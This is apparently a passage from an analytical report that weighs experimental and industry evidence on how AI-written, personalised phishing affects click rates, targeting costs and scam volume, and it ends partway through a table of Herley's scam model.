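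Researchers also count failures in different ways. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters reporters to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked. But each person received one to three emails, so the success rate per email was only 4.5% (12 of 268). For comparison, 5.8% of the millions of test emails sent by clients of the security firm Proofpoint fooled the employees who received them, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025). That is also a rate per email, so we should compare it with the 4.5%. The AI emails then look slightly less effective than ordinary tests, whereas using the 11% figure would make them look about twice as effective.

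The older volunteers' results can't show how much skill the AI contributed, because nobody in the test received a crude or human-written email. The reporters also picked the nine emails, out of several dozen, that seemed most likely to work, which would raise the click rate. But the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful and lowered the rate.

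Counting people instead of emails makes an even bigger difference over a longer period. At the hospital, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

### What a click leaves out

A person who clicks on a link may be curious or careless without being ready to hand over anything valuable. One of the older volunteers, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an email about a discount programme and said afterwards that he didn't really need a discount. Clicks can also come from email systems that open links to check whether they are safe, so Ho and colleagues had to remove clicks from Microsoft's network.

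Counting later steps gives a better idea of the danger. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, did this in a 15-month test on more than 14,000 employees of one company, recording dangerous actions such as submitting a password separately from clicks. Bethany and colleagues also recorded whether people went on to enter data, and 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked did so, or 44%. The share depended heavily on the story:

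| Story | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.5% | 10.9% | 50% |
| Solar eclipse | 8.4% | 3.3% | 39% |
| Job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% | 23% |

The supervisor's email got 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer but led about ten times as many people to enter data. Click rates can therefore understate how much a better deception helps the criminal. They could also overstate it if an intriguing email attracts people who look at the page and leave without entering data.

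Even a victim who enters a password has not necessarily lost money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but they found no credible measurement of how often a click earns the attacker money. They therefore used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9%, and applied the same rate to crude and expert emails. The results from the university suggest that the rates for crude and expert emails may differ.

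Some studies record what people say about phishing messages instead of whether they click. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written spear phishing as less suspicious than samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that tracks phishing. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those with weaker personal detail or less credible senders tended to seem more suspicious. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* said whether they would open the link, but they knew that every message was simulated phishing.

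Ratings like these can help explain why a message succeeds, but people who are looking for phishing read differently than they would in a busy inbox. Click data provide some evidence that personal detail matters. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution and found that personalised phrasing made people more likely to respond.

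### How much better expert deception does

The ratio between two click rates from the same test is more useful in other settings than either rate alone. Suppose a crude email would get clicks from 12% of a firm's staff and an expert one from 54%, but half the staff never open their email. The rates fall to 6% and 27%, which halves the gap in percentage points, but the expert email still gets 4.5 times as many clicks. Anything else that reduces both rates by the same proportion also leaves the ratio unchanged.

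Tests comparing AI with human writers support this. The AI's click rate ranged from 2.1% to 54% across the tests, a factor of about 26, but the ratio of its click rate to the human writers' ranged only from about 0.4 to 1.24. Without the 2023 tests by Heiding and colleagues and by Hoxhunt, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.24.

The ratio still doesn't apply to everyone. If a crude email already fools 30% of people, a better one can't fool 4.5 times as many, since that would exceed 100%. Better writing may also help more with some readers than with others. In November 2024, Hoxhunt's AI did better than human testers at fooling novices but worse at fooling more experienced users.

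Going from crude to expert quality seems to multiply the click rate of a single email by roughly three to five. In Heiding and colleagues' 2023 test, the human-written version got about three times as many clicks as the control, and in 2024 the experts' and the AI's emails each got 4.7 times as many. The real gap could be larger, because the control emails were probably better than most crude phishing. The researchers expected the 2024 control to fool fewer than 5% of people, but it fooled 12%. If a typical crude email fools about 2%, like the weakest emails at the hospital, an expert might do ten times as well or more. However, part of the AI's lead over the control in 2024 came from having more information about each reader, which is targeting rather than skill.

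Even a tenfold gap is small compared with the hundredfold drop in the response rate in the invented crude campaign earlier. With a fivefold gap, a criminal who sends crude emails needs only five times as many delivered messages to get the same number of clicks, as long as the extra readers are just as likely to click. The tests support the premise that poor deception still fools some people, and they suggest that the share of recipients fooled by a crude email is closer to one in fifty or one in ten than to one in ten million.

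The same results count against the premise about timing, at least for single emails. AI had roughly caught up with human professionals by 2024, and criminals can now use better models than the ones in these tests, so inexpensive phishing no longer has to be crude. But none of these tests measured how well an AI adjusts to replies, which matters much more to a criminal who has to keep a conversation going than to one who needs only a click.

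## Targeting: messages written for one person

Targeting involves two separate tasks, tailoring the message to its reader and choosing whom to write to. A criminal who has the addresses of a thousand employees could mention each person's work in the email, or could write only to the dozen who approve payments. Of the five factors in the loss, tailoring the message mainly raises the share of people who respond. Choosing better targets can raise the share who go on to pay and the average loss, even if every message is the same.

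### Reach against tailoring

Criminals have long had to choose between contacting a great many people and learning something about each of them. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why most of them contact many people in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). The paper divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. An attack is scalable if doubling that number adds very little to the cost, as with mass email. If the attacker has to spend time on each person, doubling the number doubles the cost.

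Herley's example was a spam campaign that earned $2,800 from 350 million emails. An attacker who spends an hour on each person, with that time valued at the minimum wage, can approach 386 people for the same $2,800. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. If every victim is worth the same, the careful attacker has to fool as many people as the spammer to earn as much. At a success rate that Herley quotes for pharmacy spam, one in 12.5 million, the spammer gets 28 victims, which the careful attacker can match by fooling 7% of the 386. At the rate for greeting-card spam that infected people's computers, one in about 263,000, the spammer gets 1,330 victims, more than the careful attacker would get by fooling all 386.

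Tailoring a message raises its success rate. Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing fooled 16% of people and targeted phishing fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. That gain is too small to make up for reaching hundreds of thousands of times fewer people. An attacker who works by hand therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them from outside. For everyone else, research doesn't pay. Knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth, according to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

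A spammer could escape this choice by tailoring every email automatically, as long as

**extra cost per email < increase in success rate × average gain per success**

The spam in Herley's example earned $0.000008 per email. If tailoring multiplied that by 4.5, the spammer could afford about three thousandths of a cent more per email. Six years later, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) still counted spear phishing among the attacks that don't scale.

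### The experiment at a German university

Czybik and colleagues tested whether LLMs have changed this. Of the university's 7,741 employees, 3,731 had no public information linked to their email address, which ruled out spear phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each of them one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset notice based on a template from the university's earlier phishing training, and the other was a staff survey invitation that the researchers picked from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

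The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 4,010 people with public information to receive hand-written spear phishing emails. They sorted the other 3,910 into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile an LLM had compiled on each person. In each group, 200 people got one of the two generic emails as a control. The remaining 3,310 people across the three groups got spear phishing emails written by an LLM.

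The software read up to five web pages about each person, summarised them in a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email. The researchers used small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, because they assumed that a criminal would want to avoid commercial services and because the university had privacy rules. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles, so the results probably understate what a criminal could do with a stronger model. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the other emails by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

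A week before the first emails went out, all staff got a notice about the phishing exercise, with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious.

The hand-written generic email had a click rate of 4.1%, and the LLM's generic email had 3.7%. LLM-written spear phishing had a click rate of 10.0%, or 10.4% counting only delivered emails. Hand-written spear phishing reached 24.2%, though only 99 of those emails were delivered. Czybik and colleagues conclude that LLM personalisation almost triples the click rate.

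However, that comparison mixes the two kinds of targeting. Everyone who got spear phishing had some public information, while most people who got a generic email had none. The controls make a fairer comparison possible:

| Email | Public information about recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by hand | None found | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |
| Generic, by LLM | None found | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
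| Generic, by hand | Some | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by LLM | Some | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Spear phishing, by LLM | Some | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, by hand | Some | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Among people with public information about them, the two generic emails together had a click rate of 5.9% (32 of 547). The click rate for the LLM's spear phishing was about 1.8 times as high, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. The rest of the apparent tripling comes from who received the emails. People with public information clicked on the generic emails about 1.6 times as often as people without it. The researchers seem to have unintentionally picked easier targets by sending spear phishing only to people with a web presence. Some of the people without one may have left the university or stopped reading their work email.

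Even the figure of 1.8 depends on the two generic emails the researchers used. The password notice resembled earlier training exercises, so staff may have recognised it. The hospital emails about passwords and vacation policy showed that the choice of story can greatly change the click rate of generic phishing. A criminal with a good generic story might get more clicks than the LLM's personal emails.

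The setting also limits the results. The experiment took place at one university, where conference invitations and requests to collaborate are ordinary emails. The advance warning probably lowered every click rate. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through. The filter probably wouldn't have caught them by their wording, since it flagged only 1 of 3,949 when the researchers tested it on them, but a real campaign also has to get past checks on the sender. The researchers counted only clicks, so the experiment can't show whether people who click on a personalized email are more or less likely to hand over a password.

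### When three cents is cheap

The 4,010 emails cost about $120 in total, or three cents each, with $20 going to web searches and $100 to a rented processor.

By Herley's rule, spending three cents per email on tailoring is more than a thousand times too expensive for spam that earns $0.000008 per email, but it can be profitable for phishing that gets a click from one reader in ten. For people with public information, tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, or about 4.5 extra clicks per hundred emails, at an extra cost of $3. Tailoring therefore pays for itself if the average click is worth more than about 66 cents to the criminal. If one click in a hundred led to a payment, the criminal would have to keep about $66 from each victim to break even. That is well below the average loss of $1,130 in the FBI's phishing complaints, although the criminal doesn't keep everything a victim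 loses.

LLMs have therefore mostly removed the old tradeoff between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each one for crimes that take hundreds of dollars from a victim. The tradeoff remains for the cheapest spam.

### Why people with the most public information clicked least

One result surprised Czybik and colleagues. The people about whom the LLM had the most to say were only half as likely to click on its emails as the others. The generic emails showed no such drop:

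| Length of profile | LLM-written spear phishing | Both generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Middle | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Longest | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

The researchers attribute the lower click rate for long profiles to how the models used them. They say that an LLM with only a few facts repeated them in a short, specific email, while one with a lot of material paraphrased and drifted away from the subject. To check this, they measured how many words carried over from the web pages to the profile and from the profile to the email. Long profiles did stray further from their sources, but the emails differed much less. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for the shorter ones. The main topics of profile and email barely overlapped for 70% of people with long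 profiles and 65% of those with short ones. These small differences don't obviously explain why the click rate halved.

These people clicked on the generic emails exactly as often as the people with the shortest profiles, which is evidence against a second explanation, that they are more careful in general. But with only 10 clicks in each group, the true rates could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. A third explanation fits both columns of the table. Academics with a large web presence already get many flattering invitations from conferences and journals they have never heard of, and they may have learned to delete them. A password notice or a staff survey wouldn't trigger that habit. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't vary how much information the LLM had about the same kind of person. They could have tested this directly by giving the model only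 part of some long profiles.

Whatever the reason, for people with the longest profiles the LLM's personal emails did hardly better than the generic ones.

### Which details help

*Engineered Persuasion* directly varied the amount of detail in phishing emails. The researchers asked 180 American workers about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write emails at four levels of detail. Each participant judged two emails from each level, which produced 1,436 usable ratings.

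| What GPT-4o knew | Average rating for convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the highest level clearly differed from the lowest in how many people said they would open the link. These percentages measure intentions, so they don't predict actual clicks, but they are still useful for comparing the levels.

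The participants also explained what had convinced them or put them off. Of their comments about personal details, two thirds gave the details as a reason to believe the email and one third as a reason to doubt it. One participant noticed that the email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of their job. Another had no events team, though the email referred to one. GPT-4o made these mistakes even though it had accurate facts from the participants. A criminal who relies on web pages would presumably make more. Of 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, often because a real colleague would have called or used the office chat.

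Among people who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest. If people behave the same way at work, personalized emails could do damage for longer, because a firm can't warn its staff about a message nobody has reported.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* suggests that LLMs use very little of the personal information they are given. The researchers collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five models write emails based on them. Most of the useful information came from the first five posts, and posts after the tenth added little. The emails contained between 17 and 50 names, places and other specifics, but only one or two were real facts about the person, and the models had invented most of the rest.

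People rating emails in a survey can easily miss invented details. The researchers split 70 people at random into two groups. One rated a sample of these LLM-written emails, and the other rated real phishing emails. On average, the LLM's emails scored 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, compared with 4.44 for the real phishing. The first group even found the LLM's emails slightly less suspicious than harmless business emails, which scored 3.11. But none of the raters was the person the email had been written for, so they couldn't know that a detail was false, as the real target could.

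The most helpful details may be about relationships. The emails in Jagatic and colleagues' experiment, which had the largest gain from tailoring, drew on the recipient's social network. In Bethany and colleagues' test at a university, emails that seemed to come from a supervisor did far better than the others. In *Engineered Persuasion*, people said they would open the link in 47.3% of the emails in which a named sender mentioned their coworker, compared with 35.1% of other emails from a named sender. The emails that mentioned a coworker were all at the highest level of detail, so other details may explain part of the difference. It is usually harder to find out online who works with whom than to find someone's job title, unless the criminal can already read somebody's email.

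### Finding people worth deceiving

A criminal who fits an email to its reader still doesn't know whether the reader has any money to take. Herley pointed out in 2016 that nobody can see directly who is a viable target. The criminal has to guess from visible signs such as an address or occupation, and when viable targets are rare, even good signs produce mostly false positives.

Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are viable targets, and that a certain sign applies to 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. A criminal who targets everyone with the sign will reach 80 viable people and 9,999 others, which is one success in 126 attempts. If the criminal's costs require one success in 20, the sign has to be about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest, but this one is only 80 times as common.

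AI has made it much cheaper to collect such signs. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and had it search the web for more about them. With GPT-4o, the agent found about 70 facts per person in five minutes, and 92% of them were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes to find 15 facts, all correct. The researchers estimated that the agent cost under $3 per person. They chose academics because much about them is public, so the agent would probably find less about most other people.

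Three dollars is a hundred times the cost of one of Czybik and colleagues' emails, and their results give little reason to think that a message based on 70 facts works better than one based on a handful. Research this deep makes more sense for choosing targets, provided that public information shows who is worth pursuing. In companies it often does, because a job title is enough to identify a chief executive or the person who pays the suppliers, and both may control far more money than they own. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the security company Trend Micro has predicted that generative AI will allow large-scale attacks on executives, which used to take a lot of expertise and effort. ("Whaling" is phishing aimed at senior people.) Herley would expect a careful attacker to choose executives, because their value is both high and visible.

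Romance-baiting depends on things such as a target's loneliness and savings, which a web search is less likely to reveal. Better profiles therefore wouldn't replace most of the screening that these operations do by talking to people.

### Whether targeting can stand in for skill

Skill still matters when the targeting is the same. In Germany, an expert writing by hand got 2.3 times as many clicks per delivered email as the LLM, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 3.4. Both used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders, and their targets came from the same pool. Access to personal facts increased the small models' clicks by a factor of about 1.8, and the expert's skill in using such facts brought a further, larger gain.

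The German comparison shows that a weak model with good information falls well short of a skilled person with the same information. It doesn't show that LLMs in general lag this far behind people, because it rests on one unusually well-qualified writer, and Heiding and colleagues' tool, which used a much stronger model, tied with human experts in a small test. Fitting the message to the reader can partly make up for a lack of skill in getting the first click. A factor of 1.8 is useful to a criminal, but it is smaller than the factor of three to five that separates crude emails from expert ones.

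Choosing the right person could make up for much more missing skill. In the FBI's figures, the average loss from business email compromise is about a hundred times that from phishing. A clumsy email to somebody who can send a supplier $100,000 could be worth more to a criminal than a skillful one to somebody with $1,000 in the bank, even if it is ten times less likely to work. People who handle large payments may be harder to fool, though, and many firms require a second person to approve a transfer. This kind of targeting also has the least evidence behind it, because none of these experiments measured whether an AI that picks its own targets finds people who lose more money.

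## Volume: when more attempts mean more victims

The argument's fourth premise is that more attempts bring more victims. It clearly holds when a criminal needs only one success. For example, someone trying to break into a company may not care which employee hands over a password.

### When one success is enough

Suppose every recipient of an email has the same chance, p, of falling for it. The chance that a given recipient doesn't fall for it is 1 − p. If recipients act independently, the chance that none of n recipients falls for it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one person does, so:

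**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With 100 recipients and a 4% click rate, about the same as for the hand-written generic email at the German university, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.96^100, or 98%. With a 1% click rate, the chance is still 63%.

| Each recipient's chance | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | Recipients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
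| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% | 74 |

Sending more emails can make up almost exactly for less skill. An email that is a quarter as likely to work needs about four times as many recipients to produce the same number of victims, which is a small obstacle to a criminal with a long staff list.

Sending more emails to the same company soon adds little, because the chance of getting at least one click can't go above 100%. At a 1% click rate, the first hundred emails bring that chance to 63%, and the next hundred add only 23 points. A criminal who doesn't care which company they break into does better by spreading the emails out. In March 2026, Microsoft saw a campaign of 1.5 million emails to more than 179,000 organisations, or about eight each. If every email had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed at about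 14,500 organisations. If the same emails were sent 500 to an organisation, they would succeed at just under 3,000.

### What breaks independence

The formula treats each recipient as an independent attempt, but a single decision can affect every copy of an email. If there is a 50% chance that a filter blocks the whole campaign, the criminal's chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many recipients there are.

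A recipient who reports an email can also help protect the others. In their 15-month test at a large company, Lain and colleagues studied a button for reporting suspicious messages. Employees reported 9.4% of the simulated phishing emails (11,035 of 117,864) and clicked on 5.7%. The same formula applies to reports, so at that reporting rate, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients reports an email is over 99.9%. The researchers concluded that a firm could detect a new campaign within minutes.

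Suppose the firm could delete every copy as soon as the first report came in, and people reported as quickly as they clicked. The criminal would then succeed only if the first person to act clicked instead of reporting. The chance of that is 5.7 / (5.7 + 9.4), or about 38%, even with unlimited recipients. Real firms react more slowly, which helps the criminal. Two thirds of the test emails carried a warning banner, which reduced clicks. Without a banner, the click rate was 10.1%, and the same calculation gives about 52% if people report such emails equally often.

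This defence is weaker when every recipient gets a different message, because a report of one message then helps the firm less in finding the others.

### 28 sales from 350 million emails

Most fraudsters want as many victims as possible. If they make n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of victims is n × p. This number has no upper limit, so more attempts keep adding victims as long as p stays steady as n grows.

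In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how much spammers can achieve with enormous volume and very little skill. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so the researchers could count potential victims without creating new ones. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another told people they had received an electronic postcard and offered them a program to view it. The real version of that program would have added their computers to Storm.

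| Stage | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 |
| Emails sent per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

Herley's spam example used these results. The 28 shopping baskets were worth $2,731.88, though the researchers stopped each purchase at the checkout and can't be sure everyone would have paid. They estimated they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day. Sending far more emails brought in more money, but extremely little per email.

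A success rate of one in 12 million is far lower than the rates in the workplace tests, where even the weakest emails fooled about one person in fifty. Part of the difference is that buying something is a bigger step than clicking. About 0.3% of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy, while 8% of the postcard site's visitors ran the program.

Filtering probably explains much of the rest. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and checked where the emails ended up. About one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. The workplace tests mostly bypassed filters, so they measured how people respond to emails they receive. About one pharmacy email in 33,000 led to a visit, which would fit a click rate of one in fifty if only one email in 660 reached somebody who read it.

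Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Filters have changed a lot since 2008, and a pharmacy advertisement differs from a scam that imitates a request from someone's employer. The study is better evidence of how much delivery matters than of how many people would fall for a modern scam.

### What filters can still catch

A filter can examine an email's content, or where the email came from and where its links lead. When the same text arrives in thousands of inboxes, a filter that identifies one copy can block the rest. Spammers were already varying their text in 2008, when Storm filled templates with words from lists so that no two emails were the same. An LLM can rewrite the entire message, and the German university's filter almost never caught such emails by their wording.

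Rewriting an email's text doesn't hide the computers that send it or the websites that collect the passwords. Of the computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blacklist of known spam sources. Most were on the list before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and half of those added later were on it within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's emails after it was listed. Sending more emails can therefore reduce the share that arrive, because it gives defenders more chances to identify the sender.

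Criminals still share infrastructure. According to Microsoft, a service called Tycoon2FA supplied other criminals with fake login pages and the servers to run them. Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted it in early March 2026. Emails linking to the service fell by 15% that month, and many of the pages became harder to reach. OffSeq's *Email threat landscape*, a security site's summary of Microsoft's data for the following quarter, reports a 92% drop in Tycoon2FA-related phishing. But the service accounted for only about 11 million of the 2.6 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected in March, so even a complete shutdown would hardly have changed the total.

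Taking down a website can also prevent losses from emails that have already arrived. In the Storm study, most visitors to the pharmacy site came within a day of the email, but 10% came between a week and a month later. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes another operation against shared infrastructure, which targeted both a Chinese-language marketplace selling tools for large-scale phishing and a group of operators linked to it. Better AI writing wouldn't have protected either service.

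### Sending more emails to the same people

Storm's 347.6 million pharmacy emails went to 213.8 million different addresses, so more than a third were repeats. Two workplace studies show what repeated attempts can achieve when emails reach the inbox. Lain and colleagues tested employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT, while Ho and colleagues tested hospital staff.

| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
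|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Test emails per person | 8 in 15 months | Up to 8, one a month |
| Average click rate per email | 5.7% | About 13% |
| Clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Clicked at least twice | 10% | 26% |
| Predicted to click at least once, if all clicks were independent | 37% | About 65% |

More people fall for deceptive emails when the attempts are repeated. At the hospital, fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, so most of the people who eventually clicked had ignored at least one earlier email. Hundreds of people avoided seven test emails and then clicked on the eighth. The total number of people who had clicked kept rising throughout the study, whereas it would have levelled off quickly if only a fixed group of gullible employees had ever clicked.

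Even so, fewer people clicked than the formula predicts, because some people are much more likely to click than others. Among hospital employees assigned to training, 41% of all clicks came from someone who had clicked before. A second click gives a criminal little if they already have that person's password. In Lain and colleagues' study, the warning banners explain part of the gap, because employees who saw them were much less likely to click. Applying the formula separately to the groups with and without banners lowers the prediction from 37% to about 35%.

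One email with a better story can be as effective as many weaker ones. According to the formula, a criminal would have to send the same person about 20 emails as weak as the hospital's Outlook password notice to match the chance of a click from a single email about vacation policy. The real number is probably higher, because the formula overestimates the effect of repetition.

Neither study shows how wary people become when the volume is high. Eight tests over eight or 15 months are very different from ten scam messages a day, and neither study varied how many emails people received. In the Storm data, addresses in the United States received far more of the spam than those in any other country but had the lowest response rate. Kanich and colleagues suggest that differences between countries mostly reflect filter quality and how much people know about spam. Heavy exposure may have taught Americans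 to ignore spam, but the data can't separate that effect from better filtering.

### Why training does little against volume

Neither study found much benefit from security training. Lain and colleagues sent half of the employees to a training page whenever they fell for a test email. That half clicked 16% more often than the other half, 3,593 times compared with 3,087. The researchers suggest the training may have given people a false sense of security. At the hospital, training after a click helped only slightly, and how recently someone had taken the annual security course made no clear difference.

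More than half of the hospital employees' training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were completed. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who hadn't. People who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with, but those who finished a non-interactive page showed no such advantage. This suggests that the interactive lessons taught employees something.

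Warning banners worked much better, cutting the click rate from 10.1% to about 3.5% in Lain and colleagues' test. A short warning did roughly as well as a detailed one. A drop that large could prevent about two thirds of the losses from a scam that takes money from each victim separately, but it does little to stop a criminal who needs only one success. With 100 recipients, a click rate of 3.5% still gives a 97% chance of at least one click.

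### Which kinds of volume AI makes cheaper

Generic spam cost almost nothing to send long before LLMs. Kanich and colleagues cite a price of under $80 per million emails. That was about ten times what the pharmacy emails earned, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves instead of paying someone to send it. An LLM could save such a campaign very little on writing, since the same text can be used in millions of emails.

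Some large campaigns use almost no text. The 1.5 million emails that Microsoft saw in March 2026 had little or nothing in the body and relied on subject lines and attachments. Business email compromise also tends to start with very simple messages. In the first quarter of 2026, 82–84% of the opening emails that Microsoft detected were generic, such as a short question about whether the recipient was at their desk.

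AI makes more difference when each additional scam attempt used to take someone's time. It can write a personalised email for about three cents, and it could reduce the cost of answering people who reply. Translation may be especially useful to criminals because it lets them reach people who speak other languages, and a first message to someone new should usually bring in more money than another message to someone they have already contacted.

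Criminals can already pay for AI that varies their phishing messages. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) describes a subscription service, priced from $600 to $1,500, that makes each message unique to its recipient. The figure in the title means that attacks rose almost fifteenfold from the previous year to early 2026. Such rapid growth is much easier from a small base, and Microsoft found in the first quarter of 2026 that the type of login theft EvilTokens supports had not yet reached the scale of the main phishing techniques.

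### Has the volume of phishing risen?

If the cost of writing had been limiting phishing, cheap LLMs should have increased it greatly. The available counts measure different things. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), a quarterly series, counts the phishing emails that the company detects. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), counts distinct phishing websites, each of which may appear in thousands of emails. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* counts phishing reports from several data feeds. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, gives detections by the security firm Proofpoint, and Muncaster (2026), in *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*, gives detections by the internet company Akamai.

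| What the count covers | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails, Microsoft | First to third quarter of 2026 | 8.3 billion to 7.3 billion (down 12%) |
| Phishing websites, APWG | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 1.13 million to 1.07 million (down 5%) |
| Phishing reports, Cybercrime Information Center | February–April to May–July 2026 | 1.54 million to 2.20 million (up 43%) |
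| Phishing detections, Proofpoint | One year, published November 2026 | 1.5 times as many worldwide, 4.5 times in Europe |
| Online scam detections, Akamai | July 2025 to June 2026 | Doubled |
| Malicious calls on Microsoft Teams | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Nearly ten times as many per week |

These figures don't show a general surge in phishing. The number of phishing websites APWG (2026) counted barely changed, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. The latest months show increases. APWG's total for June 2026 was the highest for any month since April 2023. Microsoft's third-quarter figures, as reposted by OffSeq, show phishing emails rising 41% from August to September, to nearly 3 billion. That is only slightly above January's 2.9 billion, and one month isn't enough to establish a trend.

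Detection counts can also rise because a company has more customers or better filters, and they can miss attacks that people never report. APWG says email systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it.

Widespread use of AI to vary messages might increase the number of distinct subject lines, which APWG also counts. It found 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. Most of the recent rise therefore reversed an earlier fall.

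Growth has been faster outside email. One APWG member, Crane Authentication, saw phishing by text message rise by 40% and phishing by voice call by 20% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The table's steepest increase is in the Teams calls that Microsoft tracks. Recorded messages made mass scam calls cheap long before LLMs, but a call that could respond to the victim needed a person on the line. AI could make that kind of call much cheaper, although a rise in call attempts doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

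## Why crude scams pay, and what cheap conversation changes

A scammer can email a million people for very little money, but somebody has to talk to the ones who reply. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models how this work affects a scammer's choices. The title refers to emails that promise a share of a hidden West African fortune and then ask for fees. Most people recognise these emails as a scam at once, and Herley argued that this benefits the scammers.

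### Who is worth pursuing

The model uses six quantities:

- N is the number of people the scammer could pursue.
- d is the density of viable targets, meaning their share of those N people.
- G is the scammer's net gain from pursuing a viable target.
- C is what the scammer loses by pursuing anyone else.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable targets whom the scammer pursues.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom the scammer pursues.

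The population contains d·N viable targets. The scammer pursues d·tp·N of them and gains G from each. The scammer also pursues (1 − d)·fp·N people who will never pay, and loses C on each. Therefore:

**Expected return = (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N**

For a scammer who pursues everyone, tp and fp both equal 1. The return is then positive if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C. Adding d·C to both sides gives d·(G + C) > C, so pursuing everyone pays only if:

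**d > C / (G + C)**

If 1% of people are viable targets, a scam is profitable only if a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. If failures cost nothing, a single viable target is enough to make a profit. Herley considers ordinary spam close to this case.

When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to be selective. Herley assumes the scammer can score people using visible signs. In the main example, a randomly chosen viable target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. The scammer starts with the highest-scoring people and works down, stopping when pursuing the next group would cost more than it brings in.

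Suppose G is nine times C. A group is then worth pursuing if it contains at least one viable target for every nine other people. If 1 person in 10 is viable, the whole population has exactly this ratio, so the scammer can pursue anyone whose score is at least as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If only 1 in 100 is viable, that score must be at least 11 times as common among viable targets. The first four rows below give Herley's results, and the last row follows from them if C is $1 and G is $9.

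| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
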